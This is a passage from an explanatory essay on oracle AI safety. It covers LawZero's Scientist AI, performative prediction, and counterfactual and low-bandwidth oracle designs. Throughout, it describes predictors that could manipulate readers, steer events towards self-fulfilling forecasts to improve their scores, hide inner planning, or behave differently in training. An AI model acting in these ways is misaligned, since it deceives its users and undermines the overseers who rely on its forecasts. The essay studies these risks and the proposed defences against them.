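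Karnofsky and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what companies would build. Karnofsky expected AI to develop mostly as tools, since most software seemed to him to make suggestions. Yudkowsky pointed out that people notice the software that talks to them and overlook the rest. Cars change their fuel mixture and computers rearrange their memory without the user's approval. Gwern argued that even a good tool might not remain one. If its owner keeps rewarding it for better answers, small improvements can turn it into an agent without anyone deciding to build one.

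Events have mostly gone against Karnofsky's commercial forecast. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* described OpenAI and Google in 2025 as investing heavily in systems that plan and act. This is evidence about what sells, but it is little evidence about whether a capable tool is possible. Language models were answering a very wide range of questions before they were much good at acting.

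### Three properties that people run together

Only answering questions, having no goals and not planning are separate properties, and a system can have any one of them without the other two. Planning here means working out a series of steps by considering where they lead. Part of the confusion in this debate comes from treating the three properties as the same.

| System | Only gives answers | No preferences about the world | Doesn't plan |
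|---|---|---|---|
| A sales chatbot trained to maximise purchases, which steers a conversation over many messages | Yes | No | No |
| A program that searches for a proof that a software update can't crash, and installs the update when it finds one | No | Yes | No |
| A thermostat that switches on a boiler below 20°C | No | No | Yes |

The sales chatbot can affect things only through text, but it pursues a goal in the sense that matters here, because it chooses its words to get the customer's money. The update program plans its proof and then changes thousands of machines, but its search ranks only steps of logic and does not favour finding that the update is safe over finding that it crashes. The thermostat favours warm rooms and acts to get them, but no one worries that it will scheme.

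The definition of an oracle guarantees only that the system is limited to giving answers, as the chatbot is. That limit matters less as readers rely more on the answers. Having no preferences about the world does more to make a system's answers honest, but outsiders can't tell whether a system has preferences by inspecting its cables. Forbidding planning seems the least useful of the three restrictions, since a long proof or a good forecast may require planning, and planning a proof doesn't endanger anyone.

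Byrnes has suggested a narrower restriction than ruling out planning. His "non-consequentialist" oracle would search its model of the world for a fixed number of steps and give its best guess, without ever modelling the effects of that answer. It could still reason about the plans of generals and bankers. He argues that it could never be manipulative, because manipulation requires thinking about the effect of one's words, but he says how to build it is an open problem.

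Training could undo this, because manipulation can arise without anyone planning it. If a news site shows readers two headlines, keeps whichever gets more clicks, and repeats this for a year, it will end up with manipulative headlines even if its writers never thought about psychology. Similarly, an oracle that ignores the effects of its answers could learn to manipulate people if its developers keep the versions whose answers have effects the developers like. So the developers have to ignore those effects too, at least during training.

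### How the Scientist AI is supposed to work

The Scientist AI is the most developed attempt to meet this requirement. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build it. LawZero had $30 million in initial funding, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. According to *AI and World Models* (2026), the 2025 design has a world model, which learns theories that explain the evidence, and an inference engine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Bengio planned to use neural networks for both in the short term.

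Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a more exact version. A part called the Explainer proposes statements that might account for the evidence, and a part called the Predictor says how likely they are. (Fornasiere and colleagues call these the generator and the estimator.)

The process starts with the training data. Most text records what somebody chose to say, so the designers want to rewrite it with its source attached, which they call contextualisation. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of changing "The product is safe" to "Company X stated on this date that its product is safe", which is true even if the product is dangerous. The product's actual safety becomes a separate, hidden variable that the Predictor has to estimate from everything else it knows. If someone flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is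 flat, an ordinary language model might start repeating them, while the Predictor should mainly learn more about the people who make them.

Attaching sources is also meant to stop the model from absorbing human motives along with human knowledge. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* cites a finding by the AI company Anthropic that training on text about undesirable behaviour makes models more likely to behave that way. A Predictor that has to explain why a person wrote a threatening letter should be less likely to learn to write one. However, the 2026 paper lists what the rewriting must achieve without supplying a finished method, which is a large gap when the text to be rewritten is much of what people have ever written.

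When a question arrives, the Predictor can answer at once or use the Explainer. Suppose that a health office asks how likely it is to run out of flu vaccine by December. The Explainer might propose the statement "The main factory has stopped production". If the Predictor thinks this is 30% likely, and puts the chance of a shortage at 80% if it's true and 10% if it's false, the answer is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

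The office gets 31% together with the statement about the factory, so it can telephone the factory. In general, with x for the question's context, y for the event and z for the possible truth values of the proposed statements, the calculation is

Q(y | x) = Σ Q(z | x) × Q(y | x, z)

where Q is the Predictor's probability and the sum runs over z. The real system would average over a sample of such statements, because there are far too many to list.

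Fornasiere and colleagues say that the generator needn't be as trustworthy as the estimator, since a neutral estimator can reject a misleading argument. Computer scientists have long used weak but reliable checkers to get good results from powerful provers they don't trust. The comparison is imperfect because an estimator can't evaluate an explanation that nobody proposed. If the Explainer never mentions the factory, the Predictor may still assign some probability to a shortage, but it won't have the most useful explanation to work from.

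Before releasing an answer, the system uses the Predictor to check whether the answer itself could cause harm. For example, if the chance of some harm is 1% without the answer and 2% with it, answering raises the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), by about 0.70. If the increase exceeds a preset limit, the system withholds the answer.

### The case that it would have no goals

The safety argument rests mainly on a training rule called consequence-invariance in the 2026 paper. The Predictor learns by fitting a fixed set of data, and the consequences of its answers may not affect its training. Developers can't reward it for producing forecasts that users like. They also can't compare two saved versions in real use and keep the one whose forecasts turned out better, since that version might have done better by influencing events. They may record what happened and include it in the data for a later model.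 The Predictor may still predict the consequences of its own answers, as long as developers don't select it for those consequences.

The starting point of training is harmless, since a network of random numbers has no coherent aims. So is the intended end point, where the Predictor gives exactly the probabilities that the data and its starting assumptions justify. A dangerous Predictor would have to appear on the way. The paper bounds the chance of this with a simple product:

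P(training gives a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

If all possible Predictors are grouped by how well they fit the data, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If C were 100 million, the bound would be 10%, which is too high to be reassuring.

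The theorem is reassuring only if these two numbers are small, and the paper argues that they are without measuring them in a trained model. R depends on how rare dangerous Predictors are among those that predict equally well, as the paper accepts. Showing that random networks rarely pursue goals isn't enough, because they also rarely predict anything. The paper expects dangerous Predictors to be rare because serious harm would take many mutually consistent false assurances of safety, each of which would make the Predictor less accurate. This is plausible for a long campaign of deception, but less convincing for a Predictor that is wrong about only a few crucial questions, since those errors would hardly affect its average accuracy. The argument also explicitly leaves out harms that a single ordinary mistake could cause.

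The reason given for C is that training never rewards harm, so dangerous Predictors could only become more common by accident. That accident might not be very unlikely if inner optimisers are an efficient way of making good predictions. The paper replies that a hidden planner would either show up in the Explainer's stated reasons or distort the answers and make them less accurate. But it concedes that some of what a network represents may never be expressed in sentences. Getting a model to report everything it has worked out internally is an unsolved problem called eliciting latent knowledge, and the Scientist AI only partly addresses it.

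The guarantee also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or several Predictors working together. The proposal is still a real advance on Karnofsky's sketch, because it replaces the vague hope that an oracle "won't want anything" with a rule that developers can follow and claims about C and R that somebody could try to refute.

### What LawZero wants it for, and what exists

The Scientist AI's designers want it to make forecasts and suggest scientific hypotheses, but also to supervise agents. If an agent proposed to install a software patch, for instance, the Predictor would estimate the chance of damage, and other code would block the patch if that chance were too high. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail of this kind that companies could attach to existing models.

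*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that such a filter couldn't reliably block every harmful request to a more powerful agent, and that if the filter were equally capable, there would be no clear reason to use the agent. Bengio accepts part of this. He told The Guardian that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it watches. The best answer to the objection is probably that companies will use agents anyway. In Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), he acknowledges that most leading laboratories are still betting on them, under pressure to make money quickly and cut costs. A guardrail that catches most harmful actions would then be worth having, though it would fall well short of the original hope that people could do without agents.

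LawZero's output in 2026 has been mostly theory. Besides the safety paper, it lists an experiment on language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The researchers disturbed a model's internal signals while it read one sentence of a text, then asked it which sentence it was. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Some of these disturbances resemble ones that developers use in training, so a model might be able to notice when it is in training and behave differently then. This is a reason for caution in judging a model's motives from its behaviour during training, although the experiment doesn't show that any model behaves differently.

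The complete Scientist AI system is still under construction, so nobody can yet say whether it would forecast as well as an ordinary language model of the same size. Fornasiere and colleagues write that they are testing each component at increasing scales. In July 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said would be essential for training and evaluating the core components at scale.

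### Forecasters that plan their own searches

AI forecasters mostly get their accuracy by choosing what to search for as they go, which the Scientist AI is designed to avoid. Typically a language model reads the question, runs a search, reads the results and decides what to look for next. Suppose someone asks whether an airline will file for bankruptcy by June. The first article mentions a large loan that falls due in March, so the forecaster looks up the lender and finds that it has just refused to extend another company's loan. A procedure that only searched for the airline's name would probably have missed the refusal.

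LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that separate code, which people can audit, would handle searches and tool use. Something still has to choose what to learn, as Yudkowsky points out, and this design moves that choice out of the Predictor. Code that works through a fixed list of searches is easy to check, but it won't follow the loan. It can do so if it uses a trained model to choose each next search, but then the system as a whole is planning and acting. The guardrail could still check each search for harm, although the paper's guarantee doesn't extend to agents that people build around the Predictor.

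Developers can reduce the risk by training a forecaster on questions that have already resolved and letting it search only a stored copy of the web. Its searches don't reach outside servers and its forecasts can't change past outcomes, so it has no opportunity to learn that influencing events improves its score. It would still learn to pursue information over many steps, and it would keep this skill when its owner connected it to the live internet.

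Confinement probably reduces accuracy much more on some questions than on others. A fixed list of sources, such as hospital admissions, vaccination counts and figures from earlier winters, may cover most of what matters for predicting the number of flu deaths in the health office's report of 1 May. On the airline question, a forecaster that can't follow the loan is likely to do worse, and a hedge fund would have an obvious reason to buy one that can.

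## Answers that change the outcome, and designs meant to prevent it

An oracle that works only from a fixed folder of documents still affects the world when people read its answers. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that estimates how likely an applicant is to default on a loan. The forecast is self-fulfilling because a high estimate leads the bank to charge a high interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay and a default more likely. Traffic forecasts tend to be self-defeating. If a navigation service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up.

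Perdomo and colleagues call forecasts of both kinds performative. The effect of such a forecast depends on who acts on it. A nine-cent forecast that one analyst reads probably changes nothing, but a forecast that every bank in a country relied on could affect the whole economy. The form of the answer may matter too. In an experiment on a national sample, published polls shifted people's support for policies, while published probabilities had no effect.

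### When a published forecast can still come true

The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this effect ruined economic forecasting altogether. He argued in 1928 that any forecast with enough authority and reach would change the activity it described and so invalidate itself (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*).

*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) separated private forecasts, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which do, and asked when a public forecast would still come true. Herbert Simon asked the same question that year about elections, where a published forecast can win a candidate votes or lose them. Both concluded that a public forecast is right if it brings about the outcome it predicted. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

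Suppose that a bridge has a 90% chance of a traffic jam if the announced chance is zero, and that every ten percentage points in the announcement keep enough drivers away to cut the real chance by eight. Once a service announces q, the chance of a jam is 0.9 − 0.8q. Announcing 90% cuts it to 18%, and announcing 10% leaves it at 82%, so both announcements are badly wrong. An accurate announcement has to satisfy

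q = 0.9 − 0.8q

which gives q = 0.5. If the service announces 50%, the chance of a jam is 50%.

Simon used a square diagram to show why an accurate announcement often exists. The announced probability runs along the bottom and the resulting chance runs up the side, so accurate announcements lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The response to the forecast is a curve from the left edge to the right edge. If the response is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, the curve must touch the diagonal at some point. That point is called a fixed point, and the announcement there is accurate.

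With a jump, there may be none. Suppose that a city has a 90% chance of running out of water by August. The water authority will ration water if the announced chance exceeds 50%, and rationing cuts the real chance to 10%. If the oracle announces 50% or less, the authority does nothing and the chance is 90%. If it announces anything higher, the chance is 10%. No announcement is accurate, however much the oracle knows. (It could state both figures, 90% without rationing and 10% with it, but forecasts that depend on a decision have problems of their own.)

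A jump like this usually comes from one decision-maker with a rigid rule. Drivers differ in how much warning they need before they change route, so a crowd's response is smoother than an official's and a fixed point is more likely to exist. But a fixed point isn't guaranteed, even in markets. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist in otherwise well-behaved model economies unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

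In these cases, calibration is easier to achieve than accuracy, so it is less informative. Suppose the oracle answers the water question for a thousand cities, announcing 50% in half of them and 51% in the rest. The first 500 cities do nothing, and about 450 run dry. The others ration, and about 50 run dry. About half of all the cities run dry, so the forecasts look almost perfectly calibrated if one groups the two announcements together, yet each one was wrong by about 40 points. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can even meet a demanding standard of calibration and still have the worst expected loss available.

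Where a fixed point exists, the forecaster still has to find it, usually by retraining on recent outcomes. If the bridge service starts by announcing a 90% chance of a jam, jams occur on 18% of days. It then announces 18%, and jams occur on 75.6% of days. When it announces 75.6%, they occur on 29.5%. The swings shrink by a fifth each time, and the announcement settles at 50%. If drivers reacted more than one-for-one, the swings would grow. Under the water authority's rule, a retrained forecast would alternate between 90% and 10% forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges when outcomes respond weakly enough to the forecasts and the loss function is well-behaved. Retraining can fail to converge if any of their conditions doesn't hold.

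An inaccurate forecast can still be useful. If a forecast of a 90% chance of a water shortage leads a city to ration water and avoid the shortage, the forecast has helped the city despite its poor Brier score. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, observes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that turn out false because somebody acted on them.

### Why accuracy alone is a bad reward

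The expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where p is the true chance of the event and q is the announced probability. Honesty minimises only the second term. If p depends on q, a forecaster can also improve its score by choosing a q that pushes the event closer to certain or impossible, which shrinks the first term.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the chance is 60% plus a fifth of the announced probability. The accurate announcement is 75%, because 60 plus a fifth of 75 is 75, and its expected score is 0.1875, where lower is better. Announcing 83.3% raises the real chance to only 76.7%, so the forecast is almost seven points too high, but its expected score improves to 0.1833.

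They call a prediction stable if it is the best response to the outcomes it produces, and optimal if it gets the best score once its own influence counts. The coin's stable announcement is 75% and its optimal one is 83.3%. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, neither property implies the other in general. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the same split as two ways for a forecaster to predict well, by learning what the world is like or by steering it towards something easier to predict. A video service, for example, can find out what its viewers like, or show them one kind of video until they like it.

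The gain from steering is small in the coin example. It gets more worrying when a question has several fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if they expect one. After an announcement of q, the chance of a run is

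f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

The last term vanishes when q is 10%, 60% or 90%, so all three are accurate announcements. Working out the expected Brier scores from this formula gives the following:

| Announced chance of a run | Real chance after the announcement | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
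| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The honest announcements of 10% and 90% get the same score, and that score doesn't include depositors' losses, so an oracle rewarded only for accuracy would have no reason to prefer a healthy bank to a collapsing one. If it didn't have to be honest, it would get its best score by announcing that a run was certain, which would make one almost certain.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that the trouble isn't peculiar to the Brier score or to bank runs. For every strictly proper scoring rule, they can construct a situation in which exactly one accurate announcement exists and some inaccurate one scores better. If one draws the response to the forecast at random from a broad class of smooth functions, an accurate announcement strictly between the extremes almost never gets the best score. The size of the error depends on how much influence the forecast has. For yes-or-no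 questions under the Brier score, the error of the best-scoring announcement is at most the strength of the influence times the announcement's distance from 50%. The coin reaches this limit, since a fifth of 33.3 points is 6.7 points. (On the bridge, honesty happens to be optimal because the accurate announcement is exactly 50%.)

They also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes in about 950 randomly generated worlds. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, equivalent to moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. The distance was above 0.138 in a quarter of the worlds. Real events don't respond to forecasts the way random matrices do, so these figures show only that sizeable errors can occur without a carefully chosen example.

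### How a predictor might end up steering

All this assumes that the oracle takes its own influence into account, and it isn't obvious why a machine trained only to predict would do so. Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, an informal story about a prediction machine, has become the usual reference for the idea that a system could move towards self-fulfilling prophecies even though nobody programmed it to influence anything.

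A learner can reach a fixed point without looking for one. Suppose the newspaper's AI retrains on how often banks fail after its forecasts. If it starts at 50%, the real chance is 47.6%, so it lowers its next forecast and keeps drifting down until it reaches 10%. If it starts at 65%, it drifts up to 90%. The starting forecast determines whether the bank is likely to survive or collapse, without anyone choosing the outcome. A more capable predictor might foresee the drift and announce the end point immediately, which would be close to searching for fixed points.

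*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence. It might contain a search that compares possible forecasts by their expected scores. Developers or markets might keep whichever systems have the best records, including systems that earned their records by steering outcomes. A system trained entirely on historical data might generalise badly once people start using it, because its training never distinguished stating what will happen from stating whatever will turn out to match. And some future training method might not rely on the gradual adjustments developers use now.

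Keeping the oracle ignorant of its own existence might not prevent self-fulfilling predictions. The oracle could notice from the news that some machine's predictions keep coming true, without knowing that it is that machine. It could then forecast well by guessing what the machine will say.

### Scoring forecasters differently

A scoring rule might reward honest forecasts even when they affect events. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some scoring rules can make the error as small as one likes if the strength of the forecast's influence has a known limit. But under these rules, the stakes vary absurdly from one probability to another. The researchers compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for precision near two-thirds and a few cents for the same precision near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily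 small.

A more promising approach is to hold the outcome fixed while adjusting the forecast. The developer observes what happened after the last announcement, moves the forecast closer to it, and gives the system no credit for the change in outcome that the new forecast will cause. Under suitable conditions this leads to an accurate announcement. A prediction market works similarly if each trader is small, because a trader who can't move the price gains nothing by trying to steer the event. The forecasts are then honest or nearly honest, but which fixed point they reach depends on arbitrary factors such as the starting forecast. In the bank example, retraining this way from 65% still leads to a 90% chance of a run.

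Hudson proposes using two forecasters and rewarding each for the difference between its score and the other's. Both face the same outcome, so p(1 − p) cancels out, and neither gains by making the outcome more predictable. A forecaster can beat the other only by being closer to the truth. The forecasters predict what would happen under each option the user might choose, because their forecasts affect the outcome through that choice. With suitable rules for combining the forecasts, Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the user picks the option they would have preferred had they known the truth, and gets honest forecasts for it. Among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones, where one forecaster's gain is the other's loss, achieve this, so this kind of honesty probably won't arise by default.

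Hudson tested the idea in a simulated world with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. Models with an ordinary reward became very accurate about whatever option the simulated user picked, because they steered the user towards predictable ones. Their forecasts across all the options got worse overall, and the user's benefit stopped growing. Models with the zero-sum reward kept improving on both measures. In models that had already learned to steer, zero-sum training between two slightly different predictions from the same model reduced steering more than training that ignored the forecast's influence.

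That result is encouraging, but the experiment used a tiny world, and the proofs assume both forecasters have the same information. The method also needs a complete enough list of options. If a professor asks which restaurant to choose for lunch without listing the dishes, the forecasts can still influence what the professor orders.

### The counterfactual oracle

Another approach is to reward an oracle only when nobody reads its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this design a counterfactual oracle. It works as follows:

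1. A user asks for the value of F, some quantity that a machine can measure later, such as a company's profit in three months.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o, before anyone knows whether people will see it.
3. With a small probability, a random process triggers an erasure event, which hides the answer from everyone. An automated system waits for the real value of F, compares it with o, and gives the oracle its reward.
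4. If no erasure happens, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, and S is a proper scoring rule such as −(F − o)². If erasures happen 1% of the time, the oracle gets zero in the other 99% whatever it answers. Its expected reward is the chance of an erasure times its expected score during one, so only the score during an erasure can influence its choice.

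During an erasure nobody has read o, so o can't affect F. The usual reason for honesty then applies again, and the best answer is

o = E(F | E)

The E outside the bracket stands for expected value, and the one inside stands for the erasure event. The oracle reports the expected outcome if nobody reads its answer. This resembles Grunberg and Modigliani's private forecast, except that people usually get to read the answer afterwards.

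The design gives a sensible answer to the water question, even though no answer would be accurate once made public. If the authority hears nothing, it won't ration water and the city will have a 90% chance of running dry, so the oracle says 90%. The authority then rations water, and the city will probably be fine. The answer is the warning the authority needed, though not an accurate forecast of what happened.

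Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the difference with 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, the companies earn profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If investors and customers do see it, a company earns 70% of what it would have earned anyway, plus 60% of the announced figure. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 after the oracle announces 6. They trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, only on the erasures, when nobody saw the forecast. Its error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones, because it had learned to predict what companies would earn if nobody saw the forecast.

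The accurate announcement for this company would be 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Someone who wants to know what the company will actually earn might prefer that figure, but nearly half of it would result from the forecast. The answer of 6 contains more information about the company, and anyone who knows how the market reacts can use it to calculate the actual profit of 7.8, though in practice hardly anyone knows this. The experiment shows clearly what a counterfactual answer means, but it doesn't test safety, because a network that small has no representation of investors.

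### Limits of answers that nobody reads

The most obvious drawback is that the oracle learns only from questions whose answers are erased. If 1% of its answers are erased, it takes about 50,000 questions to produce 500 training cases. Raising the erasure rate gives it more to learn from but leaves its users without an answer more often. They also have to accept each erasure, even if the hidden answer was a warning they badly needed.

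Wei Dai, a contributor to LessWrong, equates a counterfactual oracle with online supervised learning, in which a system keeps learning from examples with known answers while people use it. In the oracle's case, random erasures select those examples. Questions that have already resolved could easily supply more, but Hudson's worry about generalisation applies to a system trained only on them, because its answers have never mattered. Random erasures at least happen in the same world as the answers that people read.

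The automated system must be able to score the answer without help. Asking whether a medical treatment works is pointless unless somebody will test the treatment when an erasure happens. The quality of the answers people read depends entirely on how well unread answers are scored. The guarantee also assumes that nothing can tamper with this scoring, and that training has produced a system that pursues only its reward. The design changes what the reward encourages, but it can't rule out an inner optimiser that pursues something else.

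Consulting a second oracle can also defeat the purpose of an erasure. If an erasure hides the water forecast and the authority asks another oracle the same question, the authority may still ration water. The first oracle could anticipate this and report 10%, the chance if somebody else gives the warning. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking the same question again after an erasure, but this rule would be hard to enforce with many competing forecasters.

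Even without a second oracle, the world in which nobody reads the forecast may become less relevant over time. If a whole country gets used to a daily forecast, a day without one is unusual, and people may react to its absence. The oracle would then accurately describe a situation that its users rarely face.

Holtman has a variant that never hides real answers, so users always get a forecast. His oracle first learns a model of how the world works. It then alters the model so that people always see a blank screen, works out which answer would be the best prediction in that imaginary world, and displays that answer in the real one.

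The oracle has to predict how people would behave if they saw a blank screen, which they never do. Holtman suggests using occasions when they saw an answer to some unrelated question. A forecast about wheat prices has no bearing on a water authority's reservoirs, so the authority's behaviour that day is a reasonable guide to what it would do with no forecast at all. This seems fine for routine questions, but it is riskier when people have consulted the oracle about every drought for twenty years. Really erasing some answers would reveal a mistake about what happens when nobody reads the answer, but in Holtman's version such a mistake could go unnoticed for a long time. He also keeps the warning about second oracles, because the people in the imaginary world might respond to the blank screen by consulting one.

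### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but restricts what the answer can be. A low-bandwidth oracle chooses its answer from a short list that its users drew up beforehand and believe to be safe. In the extreme case, the list is just "yes" and "no". Restricting the answers limits the harm any one of them can do, but it doesn't stop the answer from affecting the outcome.

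The oracle's reward has to depend on only one question. If the oracle maximized its total reward over many questions, it could accept a worse score now to make later questions easier, and a series of individually harmless answers might together cause harm. So each question is a separate episode. The oracle answers, people act and see what happens, and the episode ends when they give the reward.

Suppose that the question is which of five shares will do best next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

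R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the length of the list and r(o) is the rank of the chosen share at the end of the week. The best of the five earns the oracle 1, the second best earns 0.75, and the worst earns nothing.

Investors may buy whichever share the oracle predicts will rise most. Suppose the three most promising shares would rise by 4%, 3% and 1% if the oracle said nothing, and that being named adds two percentage points. If the oracle names the second share, that share rises by 5% and comes top. The prediction would also have come true if the oracle had named the first share, so it can choose between the two for any reason or none. If being named added only half a point, the first share would be the only answer that could come true.

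A question of the latter kind is top-answer-preserving, meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle speaks. Formally, with ∅ for a blank answer,

argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′))

where argmax picks out the answers o′ with the highest expected reward. The left side judges each possible answer by what happens after silence, and the right side judges it by what happens after the oracle gives it. When the condition holds, a low-bandwidth oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual one. Which of ten towns will get the most rain tomorrow is a safe question, since clouds don't respond to forecasts. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome is enough to make it likely.

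The condition is clear but hard to apply. To know whether a question meets it, people have to know how they and everyone else would react to each possible answer, which may be no easier than answering the original question. The condition is still a useful test in simple cases, and a user who can't tell whether a question meets it should probably ask a different one.

People who trust messages of up to five bits, which allow 32 different answers, may also be tempted to combine messages from two oracles into one of ten bits, which allows 1,024. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept this only if users can check and reward the first message before asking for the second. Otherwise both rewards may depend on the combined message, whose safety nobody has examined.

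### What people found worth asking

These restrictions make it hard to think of a good question. In *Contest*, a 2019 post on LessWrong, Armstrong offered $1,000 for suggestions: $350 for the best question for each design and $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work.

His own example was choosing among a million AI safety projects. Nobody can check directly whether the oracle picked the best one, because that would mean funding them all. So the funder asks a low-bandwidth oracle to name a team, picks a second team at random, funds both for a year, and rewards the oracle if the named team does better. The funder's judgement can be entirely subjective, with no need to define a good project in advance. (Choosing among a million projects takes about 20 bits, well beyond the five in the earlier example.) For a counterfactual oracle, the funder promises to fund two random teams and compare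 them if an erasure happens, then asks the oracle which team would win such comparisons most consistently.

The best entries for the counterfactual oracle asked it to predict work that people would otherwise have done themselves. Armstrong gave the prize in this category to Wei Dai. The oracle could, for example, predict the most popular future posts on an AI safety forum. If an erasure happens, the researchers write their posts as usual and an automated system measures how closely the prediction matches them. Otherwise, the researchers can read the predicted posts and build on them. Another entrant proposed promising to write the most useful possible message to one's past self a week from now, and asking the oracle to predict it. The message could contain scientific results or the location of a disaster.

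These ideas are attractive because the questioner doesn't have to work out what to ask, but they require long answers, which brings back some of the danger. Even if the oracle has no goal of misleading anyone, its prediction is only as trustworthy as whoever would have written the text. If a hostile AI were going to write some of the forum's posts, an accurate oracle would reproduce them. One commenter worried about chains of predictions, in which each message repeats part of a later one and so carries a bad influence back from much further ahead. The discussion produced a partial remedy, in which people stop using all oracles for N days after an erasure on a question that looks N days ahead. That breaks the chain, but a single bad message can still get through, and the rule works only if everyone with an oracle follows it.

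## Forecasts of what would happen under each choice

A water authority deciding whether to ration needs two forecasts, one of the chance of running dry if it rations and one of the chance if it doesn't. Each is a conditional forecast, meaning a forecast of what will happen if a stated condition holds. A single forecast that doesn't specify the choice averages the two chances, weighted by how likely each choice is. If rationing cuts the chance from 90% to 10%, and the forecaster thinks the authority is equally likely to ration or not, that single forecast is 50%, which doesn't help the authority decide.

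Conditional forecasts are also harder to check. If the city rations, August provides a little evidence about the 10%, but nothing will ever show whether the 90% was right. The forecast for the rejected option never resolves. (The hospital ward avoided this problem because renting it had no effect on the flu, so one forecast served for both options.)

### How a helpful policy can look harmful

Imagine a region where reservoirs are low in half of all springs and full in the other half. The authority usually rations when they are low:

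| Reservoirs in spring | How often the authority rations | Chance of running dry with rationing | Chance of running dry without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Full | 10% | 5% | 10% |

Rationing helps in both kinds of year. But consider a forecaster who doesn't know how full the reservoirs are and has to say how likely the city is to run dry, given that the authority rations. Nine times out of ten, rationing means that the reservoirs were low, so the answer is

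0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 5% = 45.5%

Given no rationing, the forecast probability of a shortage is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10% = 17%. Someone who compared the two forecasts would conclude that rationing makes a shortage more than twice as likely.

The effect of rationing is the difference in risk between always rationing, however full the reservoirs are, and never rationing. If the authority always rationed, the chance of running dry would be 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 5% = 27.5%. If it never rationed, the chance would be 45%. Rationing therefore cuts the risk by 17.5 percentage points, although the conditional forecasts seem to show it raising the risk by 28.5 points.

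Statisticians write the first kind of probability as P(Y | X), the chance of Y in the cases where X happens. The second kind is P(Y | do(X)), the chance of Y if somebody makes X happen, regardless of what would otherwise have caused it. The two differ here because of confounding, which means that the state of the reservoirs influences both the decision and the outcome.

The forecasts of 45.5% and 17% are calibrated, and nobody without news of the reservoirs could expect a better Brier score, so the authority can misread them even if the forecaster has a good track record. The same mistake is familiar from medicine. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight points out in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that people with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But people with high levels also tend to be thinner and richer and to smoke less,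 and randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin reduces the risk of death slightly, if at all.

In the rationing example, telling the forecaster how full the reservoirs are solves the problem. In a spring when they are low, the forecasts become 50% with rationing and 80% without, which is a fair comparison. An official can do this more easily with a private oracle than with a public market, since the information can stay confidential. But a choice can also reveal something about the person making it. Dynomight imagines that Tesla's chair is considering whether to fire Elon Musk, amid rumours that she wants to ruin him. Firing him might improve the company slightly, but it would also suggest that the rumours were true and that she might go on to wreck Tesla to destroy his wealth. A good forecaster would predict a lower share price if she fired him, even if the firing itself would raise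 it.

### Misreporting the rejected option

Even a forecaster who understands all this may have a reason to lie. Suppose a hospital asks an oracle about two treatments and uses whichever one the oracle says is more likely to work. Treatment A works 60% of the time and treatment B 5%. The oracle gets a Brier score for its forecast about the treatment the hospital uses.

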